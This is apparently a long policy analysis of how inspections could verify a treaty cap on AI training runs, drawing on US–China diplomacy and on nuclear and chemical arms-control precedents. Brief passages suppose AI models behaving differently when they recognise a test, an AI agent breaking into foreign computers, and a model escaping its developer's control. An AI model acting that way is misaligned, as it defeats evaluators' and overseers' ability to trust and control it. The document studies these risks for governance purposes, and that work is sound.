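| Military use | Keep military computing in other buildings | Commercial data centres may also have military customers |
| Targeting information | Delay giving exact locations | Inspectors have to find the building eventually |

Military use is particularly hard to shield from inspectors. In a chemical plant, the host can cover a machine or lock a room. But a rack of rented servers may work for a hospital one minute and an army the next, so covering the rack can't shield only the military work. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. An inspector may therefore have to judge whether a capability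 is dangerous, which is harder than testing for a substance.

The host could ask to exempt the chips that do military work from inspection. But if it exempted 5% of the 20,000 chips, those 1,000 chips could reach the cap in about ten months, and the exempt chips at ten such sites could together reach it in one month. Scher and Thiergart would instead build AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, but this wouldn't help if the armed forces rent computing from a commercial data centre.

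Inspectors also learn little about what happens between visits. All 20,000 chips together could reach the cap in about two weeks, so a host could start a forbidden run after one monthly inspection and finish before the next. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who studied 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties, recommend continuous monitoring as the main method. Inspectors would follow up anomalies and make routine visits to the largest sites.

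### Inspectors or devices

Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors' access can make up for immature technology. If no device can reliably tell training from other work, inspectors can read the code that the chips are running. An inspector could read the code once while measuring the chips' power use, and on later visits check only whether the power use still matched. To limit leaks, the inspectors who read the code could live on the site and have little contact with their own government.

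Scher and colleagues make a similar assumption in their draft treaty. They expect chips that can report reliably on themselves to take two to five years to develop, and the treaty would give inspectors continuous physical access until then. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", though labour-intensive.

The opposite argument is that states need the technology because they won't tolerate so much access. Cankaya wants to avoid manual inspection where possible, partly to protect secrets and partly because inspectors could not check millions of jobs a day. His system still depends on physical security. Guards or cameras would record who enters the building and what they touch, and inspectors would examine randomly chosen parts of the monitoring equipment. *If you can't trust then verify*, a forum post about Cankaya's work, says that adversaries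 can agree to physical inspection but probably not to a chip that both trust.

Inspectors given access to a data centre could count its chips and trace its cables today without new technology, and the host would give away fairly little. Access is a poor way to check what the software does, because a government would need extraordinary political will to let a rival read its most valuable code. For software checks, it is therefore worth waiting for devices that reveal only the result of a check, but visits to count chips could start much sooner.

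Inspections also make it harder to protect AI models from theft. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design that protects model weights partly by restricting physical access. An inspection treaty would require the operator to admit inspectors from the state most likely to want those weights.

### Chinese inspectors in Virginia

Chinese inspectors at a data centre in Virginia would want the same register, short notice and right to question engineers. Under the draft treaty, an American company would also need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector for each run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations. A site with 20,000 chips could complete a run of that size in about 20 minutes, so a Chinese inspector could hold up much of its ordinary research.

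The United States has limited inspections on its own territory before. When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, it required the President to certify that no sample taken in the United States would go to a foreign laboratory. The 1998 law implementing the convention lets the President refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, although the convention allows no such refusal. Scher and colleagues cite this law as a precedent for making private companies obey a treaty, but it is equally a precedent for exemptions.

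The closest AI equivalent of a chemical sample is a segment of training that the host sends away to be re-run. If Congress applied the same rule to these segments, the neutral data centre would have to be in the United States, or the re-run would have to take place inside the inspected building, as Cankaya proposes. China could perhaps accept either. A presidential right to refuse inspections would be more damaging, because the site could complete a forbidden run during a two-week argument over access. China would also insist on the same right for its own leader.

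The American agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency has a similar gap. The Additional Protocol, which gives the agency wider access to nuclear sites and information, has been in force for the United States since 2009. It excludes activities of direct national security significance, and Washington decides which ones those are. This exclusion matters little to other countries, because the United States openly has nuclear weapons and the agency is not trying to find out whether it is building them. Under a cap on training runs, however, China would most want to inspect American data centres. If Washington decided that all leading AI models had direct national security significance, a similar exclusion would leave almost nothing to inspect.

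Despite these exemptions, the United States might still accept some inspections. It let Soviet officers watch the gates of a private company's missile factory in Utah, and under New START it let Russian officers into its missile bases. In both cases it wanted the treaty, had equal inspection rights in the other country and let the inspectors examine only agreed objects. Chinese inspectors who counted chips and traced cables would be closer to this precedent than inspectors who read an American company's code.

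The United States might accept neutral inspectors more readily than Chinese officials, but using them would be unusual in a treaty between two states. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* counts 61 verification mechanisms in bilateral agreements, of which 58 used the parties' own inspectors. An international body would also have trouble recruiting. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, international nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. If the body borrowed specialists from governments instead, it would risk repeating UNSCOM's experience in Iraq.

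### Warrants, private owners and Chinese equipment

Companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft own most of the large American data centres, so Congress would have to pass a law requiring them to admit inspectors. The draft treaty lets large data centres stay privately owned. Owners of smaller groups of chips might have to move them to a monitored site, and Scher and colleagues suggest that the government could buy private property for this purpose with fair compensation.

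The Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches would still apply, because a treaty cannot override it. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that government inspectors generally need a warrant to enter the private areas of a business whose owner objects. Routine inspections need only an administrative warrant, which a judge can grant under a general inspection plan without evidence of a crime. For chemical challenge inspections, the Senate insisted that the government obtain a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause, if the owner refuses entry.

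If an AI treaty had the same rule and a Chinese agent reported a hidden training run in Texas, Beijing might have to give the American government enough evidence to convince a judge, which could expose the agent. Meanwhile, the operator could delete the run. Congress might avoid some of these problems by requiring companies to consent to inspections in advance, for example as a condition of a licence to run a large data centre, but companies would probably challenge such a law in court.

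American policy would also make it hard for the inspectors to bring their own equipment. In 2022 the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. In January 2025 the Commerce Department banned certain Chinese software from new cars, starting with the 2027 model year, because of the risk of spying and sabotage. It did not have to find a backdoor in any particular car to do so. The United States is now extending this approach with its partners. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports that on 15 November 2026 the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and strengthening trusted supply chains.

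The United States does not allow Chinese software in cars, so it is unlikely to allow a Chinese network tap in a data centre that holds its best AI models. Its reasoning closely resembles Beijing's about the H20 chip. If American inspectors wanted to install their own taps in China, Washington would have to relax this policy or offer something else in return.

### President Trump's objection

In late 2026 the United States had no interest in a cap that would require inspections. On 19 November President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to News' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). SI, or superintelligence, is his term for AI. He added, however, that the technology had some bad elements that needed careful management. Some American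 allies want more global governance of AI. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports that the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, had called the lack of it an "enormous risk" the day before.

Trump then met Xi Jinping. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese account of the meeting mentions no specific safety mechanism. Nobody can check a promise like this, and it doesn't require either government to let anyone into a data centre.

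Trump objects to controls on AI, so making inspections less intrusive would not answer his objection. The word "globalist" leaves some room for a deal between two governments, but "anything to control" AI seems to include a cap. Washington would therefore almost certainly refuse the inspections described here at present. A later president who wanted a cap could probably defend chip counts at declared sites by pointing to the missile treaties. The Senate would be very unlikely to accept Chinese challenge inspections at military data centres or Chinese access to American training code.

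### Embedded evaluators

Some American companies are more willing than their government to let outsiders in. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for third-party evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed his own to hosting them. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same. This is a real change, because until recently outside testers mostly worked remotely, with whatever access a company chose to give them.

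AI companies' willingness to host outside evaluators is weak evidence that they would tolerate foreign inspectors. A company that volunteers to host evaluators can negotiate what they see and end the arrangement. An evaluator who steals a model can go to prison, but treaty inspectors usually have diplomatic protections, so the host may be able to do little more than expel them. Evaluators also mainly want to know whether a model is dangerous and can expect some help from its developer, whereas treaty inspectors have to consider that the company and its government may be hiding a second model somewhere else.

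China would have little reason to rely on the evaluators' findings. Cankaya assumes, as a worst case, that a government and all its domestic companies may work together to deceive the other side. On that assumption, China would find an American evaluator's report on an American company no more credible than the US government's own claims. The United States would be just as sceptical of a Chinese evaluator's report on a Chinese company.

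The evaluators could still help to prepare for inspections. They and their hosts will have to decide who may see the weights, what notes can leave the building and how to record each visit. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, includes a matrix for weighing types of access against their risks. Companies could use the evaluators' visits to rehearse a treaty inspection, much as British officials rehearsed chemical inspections at military sites. A company would give a stronger sign of acceptance if, with the US government's approval, it let evaluators chosen by another government count its chips and sample its logs.

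## China's record on verification and its position on AI

China has admitted international inspectors to its chemical plants since the late 1990s, but it has never let outsiders count its nuclear warheads. Its willingness to admit inspectors to AI data centres would depend on what it thought they would learn there and which country or organisation sent them.

### The test-ban negotiations

China raised its most detailed objections to verification during the 1994–1996 talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty provides for a worldwide network of monitoring stations, and for on-site inspections if a member suspects an explosion. China accepted both in principle but argued about who could trigger an inspection and on what evidence.

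Western governments wanted inspections under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty to be easy to start. China wanted each one to require approval by two-thirds of the treaty's 51-member executive council, or 34 votes, rather than a simple majority of 26. In August 1996 the United States and China settled on 30. An inspection can therefore be blocked if 22 members vote no or abstain, whereas blocking a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention takes 31 votes against it on a 41-member council.

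China also opposed inspection requests based on national technical means. The United States had far better satellites, so it could have chosen which evidence to show. China proposed adding satellites and detectors for electromagnetic pulses to the international network, which would have given every member the same data. Other governments did not agree, and the final treaty lets a state use its own lawfully collected technical evidence. When China signed in September 1996, it declared that it firmly opposed any abuse of verification rights to infringe its sovereignty, including through espionage or human intelligence.

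China could raise the same objections to AI verification. Baker and colleagues' six layers of verification include whistleblowers, national intelligence and staff interviews, all of which China might call espionage. Its objection to satellites has probably weakened, because it now has one of the world's largest satellite fleets and can photograph American data centres itself.

An inspection trigger like the one China accepted in 1996 would also be slow. The test-ban council has up to 96 hours to vote, and inspectors have to arrive within six days of the request. That is soon enough after a nuclear explosion, which leaves traces for weeks. But a large data centre could finish a forbidden training run and delete the evidence before inspectors arrived. An AI treaty with such a trigger would need a way to preserve the evidence until then.

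Neither China nor the United States has ratified the test-ban treaty. In 2026 officials from the two countries met quietly to discuss American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). China says it has always honoured its testing moratorium. If the treaty were in force, the United States could request an inspection, but it would need 30 votes for the inspection to go ahead.

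### 701 chemical inspections

The strongest evidence that China can accept inspections is its record under the Chemical Weapons Convention. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from the State Council Information Office, reports that China had received 701 inspections under the convention by the end of 2024, more than any other member. Of these, 508 were at civilian industrial sites. The other 193 presumably include visits that China has good reason to welcome, to places where Japan abandoned chemical weapons during the Second World War.

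These inspections are fairly unintrusive. For the most common types of civilian plant, inspectors give at least 120 hours' notice and stay no longer than a day. They work for an international organisation, and China can object in advance to individual inspectors. Inspectors check whether a plant matches its declaration, which is closer to counting chips than to reading a company's code.

These visits are also infrequent compared with what a cap on training runs would require. They total about 25 a year across the country, while monthly visits to 20 large data centres would mean 240 a year.

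In 2002, China became the first nuclear-weapon state to bring into force an Additional Protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency. However, the protocol mainly covers China's nuclear dealings with states that have no nuclear weapons. Neither it nor the American version opens the country's weapons sites to inspectors.

In the white paper, the government also supports an "internationally verifiable" ban on producing nuclear material for weapons, and a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention. Supporting these measures places little burden on China at present, because talks on the ban have been stuck for decades in a body that works by consensus, and the United States rejected a draft of the protocol in 2001. When China and Russia drafted their own treaty to keep weapons out of space in 2008, they left verification to a possible later protocol.

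China has been more wary of giving inspectorates new powers. In 2018 it voted against letting the chemical weapons organisation identify who was responsible for an attack, and the white paper still opposes attempts to bypass the convention's investigation procedures. Beijing might therefore accept inspectors who check the serial numbers of AI hardware against a register, but resist a body that can decide for itself which models are dangerous.

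### Why China does not disclose its nuclear arsenal

Reuters reports that China has consistently rejected arms-reduction talks with the United States and Russia on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads and the other two countries' at more than 5,000 each. On 19 November 2026, President Trump told Fox News that when he asked China to stop building nuclear weapons, the Chinese asked whether he would give up 2,000. A cut of that size would leave the United States with about five times as many as China.

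In the white paper, the government says that the countries with the largest arsenals should make "drastic and substantive" cuts first, and that all nuclear-weapon states should join the negotiations "when conditions are ripe". It wants each state to decide for itself how transparent to be, in light of its own security. It considers openness about "intentions and policies" the most useful kind, and gives as an example its promise never to use nuclear weapons first, which inspectors cannot verify.

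The most natural reason for China's policy is that transparency favours the stronger side, though Chinese officials do not say so outright in the white paper. As in Khrushchev's time, a small force is safer if its enemy does not know exactly where it is. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, notes that the document may disappoint readers who wanted more detail about the arsenal, but that such detail was never likely.

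China has shown a few signs of flexibility. The Arms Control Association notes that Xi Jinping's published remarks at the Shenzhen summit on 19 November left out the usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. One omission from a short statement is weak evidence of a new policy, and Kang reports that the demand still stands. China also tells some other countries about missile launches in advance, as it did before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. But its last meeting with the United States on nuclear arms control was in November 2023, and it declined to continue the talks because of American arms transfers to Taiwan.

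The same reasoning could shape China's view of an AI treaty. China has far less AI computing power than the United States, so it would have more to lose from a register of where its chips were. Beijing might also argue that the side with the most chips should give some up first. It would probably prefer a cap on the size of training runs to a freeze on the number of chips. A freeze would preserve the American lead, while a cap would stop the United States from using its extra chips for larger runs.

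### Official talks on AI

China and the United States first agreed to discuss AI risks when Xi met President Biden at Woodside, California, in November 2023. Officials met in Geneva the following May. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says in the newspaper's *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that the Chinese naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". This is largely an American view of the meeting, and a Chinese delegate might say that Washington wanted to talk about safety while blocking China's access to chips. Biden and Xi nevertheless agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

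Formal talks on AI then lapsed until 2026, when Trump and Xi met in May, September and November. The two governments described the results rather differently:

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Talks on AI "protocols" to keep powerful models from non-state actors | A dialogue between governments, with no details of its scope |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents | A dialogue based on respect and reciprocity, with a central role for the United Nations in AI governance |
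| Shenzhen, November | Human involvement in all military decisions made with AI, and "joint guardrails" | Better communication about AI risks, and AI that always remains under human control |

None of the published results includes verification. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the understanding on military AI does not appear in any written statement from the Shenzhen talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump announced the "joint guardrails" the next day but gave no details. He had spoken against controls on AI the day before the announcement, so it is hard to know how much he meant by it.

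The incident channel is the most concrete result, and it resembles the missile notifications that China already gives. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, expects that one reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. He says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. The channel would need no inspectors because each side would decide what to tell the other. Washington would therefore probably have to rely on Beijing's account if a Chinese model escaped its developer's control inside China, although Beijing might find out for itself if an American agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network.

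Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would also cover methods of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two countries would need common tests before they could check each other's results, but they can exchange methods without revealing anything about a particular model. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, but nothing announced so far suggests that verification will be on the agenda.

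Export controls will be hard to keep out of these talks. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that two Chinese ministries objected to new US limits on renting advanced chips, which came three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The white paper likewise accuses unnamed countries of restricting technology in the name of preventing proliferation. If the United States asked to count the chips in Chinese data centres, China could reasonably suspect it of also looking for smuggled ones.

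### What Chinese experts propose

Some Chinese scholars are much more specific about verification than their government. Their views are not official policy, although they may influence it. Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes the most direct case for verification in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026). Dong argues that rivals can cooperate without first building trust, because Cold War arms control relied on seismic monitoring, satellites and inspections. Dong wants outside parties to run repeatable tests on a model before its release, and AI systems to keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did.

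One way to make such a record is to include in each entry a fingerprint of the previous one. Changing an old entry would then change every later fingerprint, so anyone with a copy of the latest fingerprint would notice. This could preserve evidence while a council voted on an inspection. But like proofs, the record would not reveal a job the operator left out.

Dong also argues that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. It can do this for a single answer from a model, but not yet for a complete training run of a leading model. The proposals mostly concern how models behave, and would need to be extended somewhat to verify a cap on computing. Dong acknowledges that a model may act differently when it recognises a test, and therefore argues that verification should be "continuous, independent and jointly designed".

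The demand for joint design follows from a complaint about American safety standards. Dong thinks terms such as "frontier threshold" describe real risks but also help Washington protect its companies and justify export controls. From Beijing's point of view, an evaluation system built around American companies' closed models serves those companies. Dong also grants that Washington has little reason to accept a Chinese safety pledge that nobody outside China can check.

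Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai has a similar objection. A newsletter survey of expert opinion, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, quotes her as saying that China would not accept being brought into frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". She supports exchanges on incident reports and ways of evaluating models, if they are limited to serious risks and developing countries have a say. She does not want AI security to become a reason for treating all civilian AI, cloud services or scientific exchange as security matters. Her position would be hard to reconcile with a cap, because inspectors would have to check ordinary cloud data centres.

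Two of Dong's colleagues at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy propose smaller first steps. Xiao Qian calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and suggests technical exchanges, joint exercises and a way to report incidents. She worries that one country might mistake a malfunction in the other's AI system for a deliberate attack. Sun Chenghao wants to turn the 2024 promise about nuclear weapons into detailed procedures for assessing and controlling risk. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so the two sides would have to agree on which uses to forbid. Checking those uses would mean inspecting some of the most secret systems either country has, so it would be much harder to begin verification there than in a commercial data centre.

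Chinese computer scientists have also supported research on verification. In September 2024, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both of Tsinghua, joined Western scientists in Venice in calling for work on ways to check safety claims while protecting secrets. This is a small group, and scholars who attend such meetings or write in English are probably more interested in cooperation than most.

### The methods that fit best

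Reports signed by American chips are the least compatible with China's positions, given its objections to Nvidia's H20. Washington would have similar doubts about reports signed by Huawei's chips.

Cryptographic proofs come closest to what Dong describes. China could keep its model weights at home, and both countries could check each other's proofs, which would satisfy Cai's demand for reciprocity. In principle, this makes proofs the most acceptable method for Beijing. But they are not ready for large training runs, and they cannot reveal chips that China has not declared.

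China's actual conduct gives the most support to routine visits to declared data centres. An international body could model these visits on chemical inspections, with inspectors from many countries and an agreed list of things to check. The United States would have to accept the same visits to its own data centres. China might still refuse to declare data centres that its armed forces use, and inspectors would have to visit data centres far more often than they visit chemical plants.

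The most promising combination would therefore be international inspectors who count chips and check cables, together with records and proofs that show what the chips did. China and the United States could design any monitoring devices jointly. For undeclared sites, China would probably want a high threshold for challenge inspections and limits on the use of foreign intelligence. The 1996 compromise suggests that it would bargain over the number of votes needed to approve an inspection. The United States might find this frustrating, but it would want similar protection against Chinese requests to inspect American sites.

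### American control or verification itself?

China may object to American control rather than to verification itself. The 701 chemical inspections and China's 1990s proposal to share satellite data among all members of the test-ban treaty support this reading. Dong and Cai both object to standards that Washington sets alone, and both favour some form of mutual exchange. If so, a jointly designed system under an international body would remove most of the problem.

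China's nuclear record is harder to explain in this way. China has not published the number of its warheads, although it could do so without admitting American inspectors. It keeps the number secret to protect a smaller force. If Beijing came to see its most advanced AI models as military assets that also need secrecy, it could refuse to declare its data centres even to neutral inspectors.

The experts' openness also has no official backing so far. The white paper's section on military AI calls for human control, international law and a broad governance framework, but does not cover how to check compliance. Chinese scholars seldom publish proposals that their government strongly opposes, so Dong's article suggests that the idea is at least permissible in Beijing. But a permissible idea is well short of a negotiating position, and American researchers have likewise proposed far more intrusive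 inspections without committing Washington to any of them.

China would probably accept international visits to commercial data centres sooner than it would accept American devices in them, but it has shown no sign of being ready to propose either. A Chinese offer to hold a trial inspection at one commercial site, in return for one at an American site, would be much better evidence that China would accept verification than another statement about human control. The inspection would reveal few Chinese secrets if the inspectors only counted chips, and the offer would also test whether the United States was willing to admit Chinese inspectors.

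## Nonaligned states

China and the United States could at least inspect each other. Most other states have few AI chips and little influence over either power, so a treaty could oblige them to admit inspectors without letting them inspect much in return. States allied with neither Washington nor Beijing would share many of China's worries about spying and cut-offs. They also have their own objection, that verification can make a temporary lead permanent.

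### The nuclear precedent

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, recognises a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. All other members had to forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return they got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate on disarmament "in good faith". The treaty set no deadline for disarmament and gave inspectors no role in checking it.

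India took part in negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty but refused to sign it. It wanted the nuclear powers to accept comparable obligations, and in 1965 the UN General Assembly had called for "an acceptable balance" between the obligations of nuclear and non-nuclear powers. In 1998, shortly after India's second round of nuclear tests, the politician Jaswant Singh defended them in the article *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. India also had a security motive, since China had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb two years later.

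India eventually accepted more inspectors. Under a deal it negotiated with the United States between 2005 and 2008, it opened 14 of its 22 power reactors to the IAEA, kept the other eight closed for its own purposes, and regained access to foreign nuclear fuel and technology. It had apparently objected less to inspectors than to a treaty that would have given it a lower status than China.

Brazil joined the NPT in 1998 but has never signed the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access. In its 2008 defence strategy, Brazil said it would accept no further restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarming. It also wants to keep its naval reactor programme private. Argentina has not signed the protocol either, and Egypt refuses to sign while Israel stays outside the NPT. All three still accept ordinary inspections of their declared nuclear material.

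A cap on training runs could have the same effect as the 1967 cut-off date. American companies already have models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If the treaty let them keep those models, a Brazilian company that obeyed the cap could never train one like them. The parties could soften this effect by making the cap expire unless they renewed it, or by requiring those with larger models to give others access to them.

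Unequal terms have seldom stopped states from joining a treaty. Only India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan never joined the NPT. Most governments disliked having five nuclear powers but thought thirty would be worse, and they may reason similarly about AI. Objections to unequal terms are more likely to make them refuse additional inspections later, as Brazil has done.

### Brazil's covered centrifuges

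In early 2004 Brazil was preparing to open a uranium enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. It refused to let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges, the spinning cylinders that raise the share of uranium-235, and hid the machines behind panels. The government said its engineers had developed a valuable design with magnetic bearings and that it feared industrial espionage. Some foreign experts suspected that the panels hid technology copied from Europe.

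Inspectors can check much of a plant's work without seeing the machines. To make 1,000 kg of fuel with 4% uranium-235, a plant might take in 9,000 kg of natural uranium, which contains 0.711%, and leave 8,000 kg of waste with 0.3%. The uranium-235 has to balance:

9,000 × 0.00711 ≈ 64 kg in

1,000 × 0.04 + 8,000 × 0.003 = 64 kg out

But the balance covers only the uranium that the host declares. If Brazil had fed in undeclared uranium and removed the product through a hidden pipe, the declared figures would still have matched. The inspectors therefore had good reason to look at the equipment, though not necessarily at the centrifuges.

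Brazil and the IAEA reached a compromise that November. Inspectors could examine the pipes, valves and connections around the centrifuges, while the machines stayed covered. The plant opened in 2006. A data centre could offer something similar by letting inspectors trace every cable and read the power meters while its servers stayed closed.

Politics made this compromise easier. During the dispute, US Secretary of State Colin Powell said publicly that Washington was not worried about Brazil building a bomb. Washington gave no such reassurance about Iran, which was arguing with the IAEA over enrichment at the same time. An AI inspectorate that let friendly states cover their equipment but not unfriendly ones would confirm the complaint about unequal treatment.

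### Inspection by a neighbour

Brazil had already accepted inspectors from its main rival, Argentina. In the 1970s and 1980s, both countries developed enrichment outside international inspection, and each suspected the other of wanting a bomb. After both returned to civilian rule, their presidents visited each other's previously secret enrichment plants. In July 1991 the two governments founded the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

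Argentine inspectors check Brazilian plants for ABACC, and Brazilian inspectors check Argentine ones. Most of them work for their own country's nuclear bodies and join ABACC only for particular missions, so each state has its own experts who know the other's plants. The post of secretary alternates between the two nationalities. The two states, ABACC and the IAEA signed a second agreement in December 1991, under which the IAEA also inspects and draws its own conclusions.

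Argentina and Brazil accepted inspection of all their nuclear material through a body they jointly owned, years before they joined the NPT, which they considered discriminatory. In 2011 the main exporters of nuclear technology agreed to treat this arrangement as a temporary substitute for the Additional Protocol.

ABACC, the agency through which Brazil and Argentina inspect each other's nuclear facilities, is a less promising model for the United States and China than for Southeast Asia. Brazil and Argentina were similar in strength, neither had a weapon to give up, and their relations had improved before the inspections began. In Southeast Asia, Malaysian inspectors could count chips in Singapore, and Indonesian inspectors could count them in Malaysia. The United States and China might suspect the neighbours of overlooking each other's breaches, so they would probably want an international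 body to repeat some of the checks, as the IAEA does in Brazil and Argentina.

### Crypto AG

States that cannot build monitoring devices might prefer to buy them from a neutral country. Many governments did this with cipher machines. During and after the Cold War, the Swiss company Crypto AG sold machines to more than 120 countries, including India, Iran, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia.

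Boris Hagelin, the founder of the Swiss encryption company Crypto AG, had an understanding with American intelligence from the 1950s about which countries could buy his best machines. In 1970 the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, secretly bought the company for $5.75 million and hid their ownership through a law firm in Liechtenstein. The NSA helped design the machines. Some friendly governments received secure versions, and other governments received versions that the CIA and BND could break.

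An electronic cipher machine uses a secret key to produce a long series of seemingly random symbols, which it adds to the message. In some of the rigged machines, the series repeated much sooner than it should have. If two messages *A* and *B* use the same stretch *K* of the series, an eavesdropper can subtract one encrypted message from the other:

(*A* + *K*) − (*B* + *K*) = *A* − *B*

The key disappears, and a codebreaker can often work out both messages from the patterns of ordinary language. A customer would have noticed nothing in daily use, because the machines encrypted and decrypted correctly and the output looked random.

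The United States read Iranian messages during the hostage crisis of 1979–81 and passed Argentine ones to Britain during the Falklands War. Argentina later became suspicious, but a company representative persuaded it that its main machines were secure, and it kept buying from the company. Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months, although he knew nothing about the company's owners. The Baltimore Sun reported in 1995 that the NSA had rigged the machines, but many customers stayed. The BND sold its share in 1993, while the CIA remained an owner until 2018.

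The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed the ownership in February 2020, using internal histories from the two agencies. Later that year, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign services were behind the company, and had itself benefited from this.

A supplier's base in a neutral country is therefore weak evidence that its devices are safe. Its owners may be hidden, its employees may sincerely vouch for a product they do not understand, and its government may know and say nothing. The Soviet Union and China avoided this risk by making their own machines. Most nonaligned states could not make their own AI monitoring devices, but they could share a laboratory and insist on a published design simple enough for the laboratory's staff to understand.

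### Iran's accusation against the IAEA

Iran complains that an international inspectorate helped its enemies. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, and Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day. The United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA then withdrew its inspectors for safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation, according to the text of an IAEA report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026). Iran and the IAEA agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September, but Iran cancelled them on 20 November. A second war began in February 2026.

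Iran has made several accusations of varying seriousness. TRT World's *Iran unleashes fury at IAEA chief* reports the Iranian foreign ministry's claim that Israel used the IAEA board's resolution as a pretext for its attack. The ministry also called the agency a tool for states outside the NPT to deprive members of their rights. This is an extreme form of the inequality objection, since Israel, which never joined the treaty, was bombing plants in Iran, a member.

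In March 2026, Iran's mission in Vienna protested that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, had given media interviews disclosing confidential information about the location of nuclear material, according to the Iranian news agency ILNA. Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) reports that in November the head of Iran's atomic agency accused Grossi of passing information to the country's enemies.

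Grossi has replied that the agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a weapon, so its findings did not amount to a case for war. He has also said that attacks on peaceful nuclear sites violate international law. Days before the first attack, he in turn accused Iran of secretly obtaining confidential agency documents, and the IAEA claimed to have "conclusive evidence" of this (Shafaq News, *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust*, 2025).

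Iran has not publicly shown that inspection data guided any strike. Israel and the United States had their own spies and had watched the main sites by satellite for years, so they hardly needed the IAEA to find those sites. The accusation also benefits Iran by giving it a reason to keep inspectors out. But the agency cannot easily prove that none of its staff leaked anything, and American intelligence officers did work under cover in UNSCOM, the UN inspectorate in Iraq.

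Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but have had no access to Iran's other facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency referred Iran to the UN Security Council that month. On 13 November the agency reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. Before the attacks Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, Iran's deputy foreign minister said inspectors will not be allowed to visit the damaged sites until the war has ended permanently and Iran's conditions are met.

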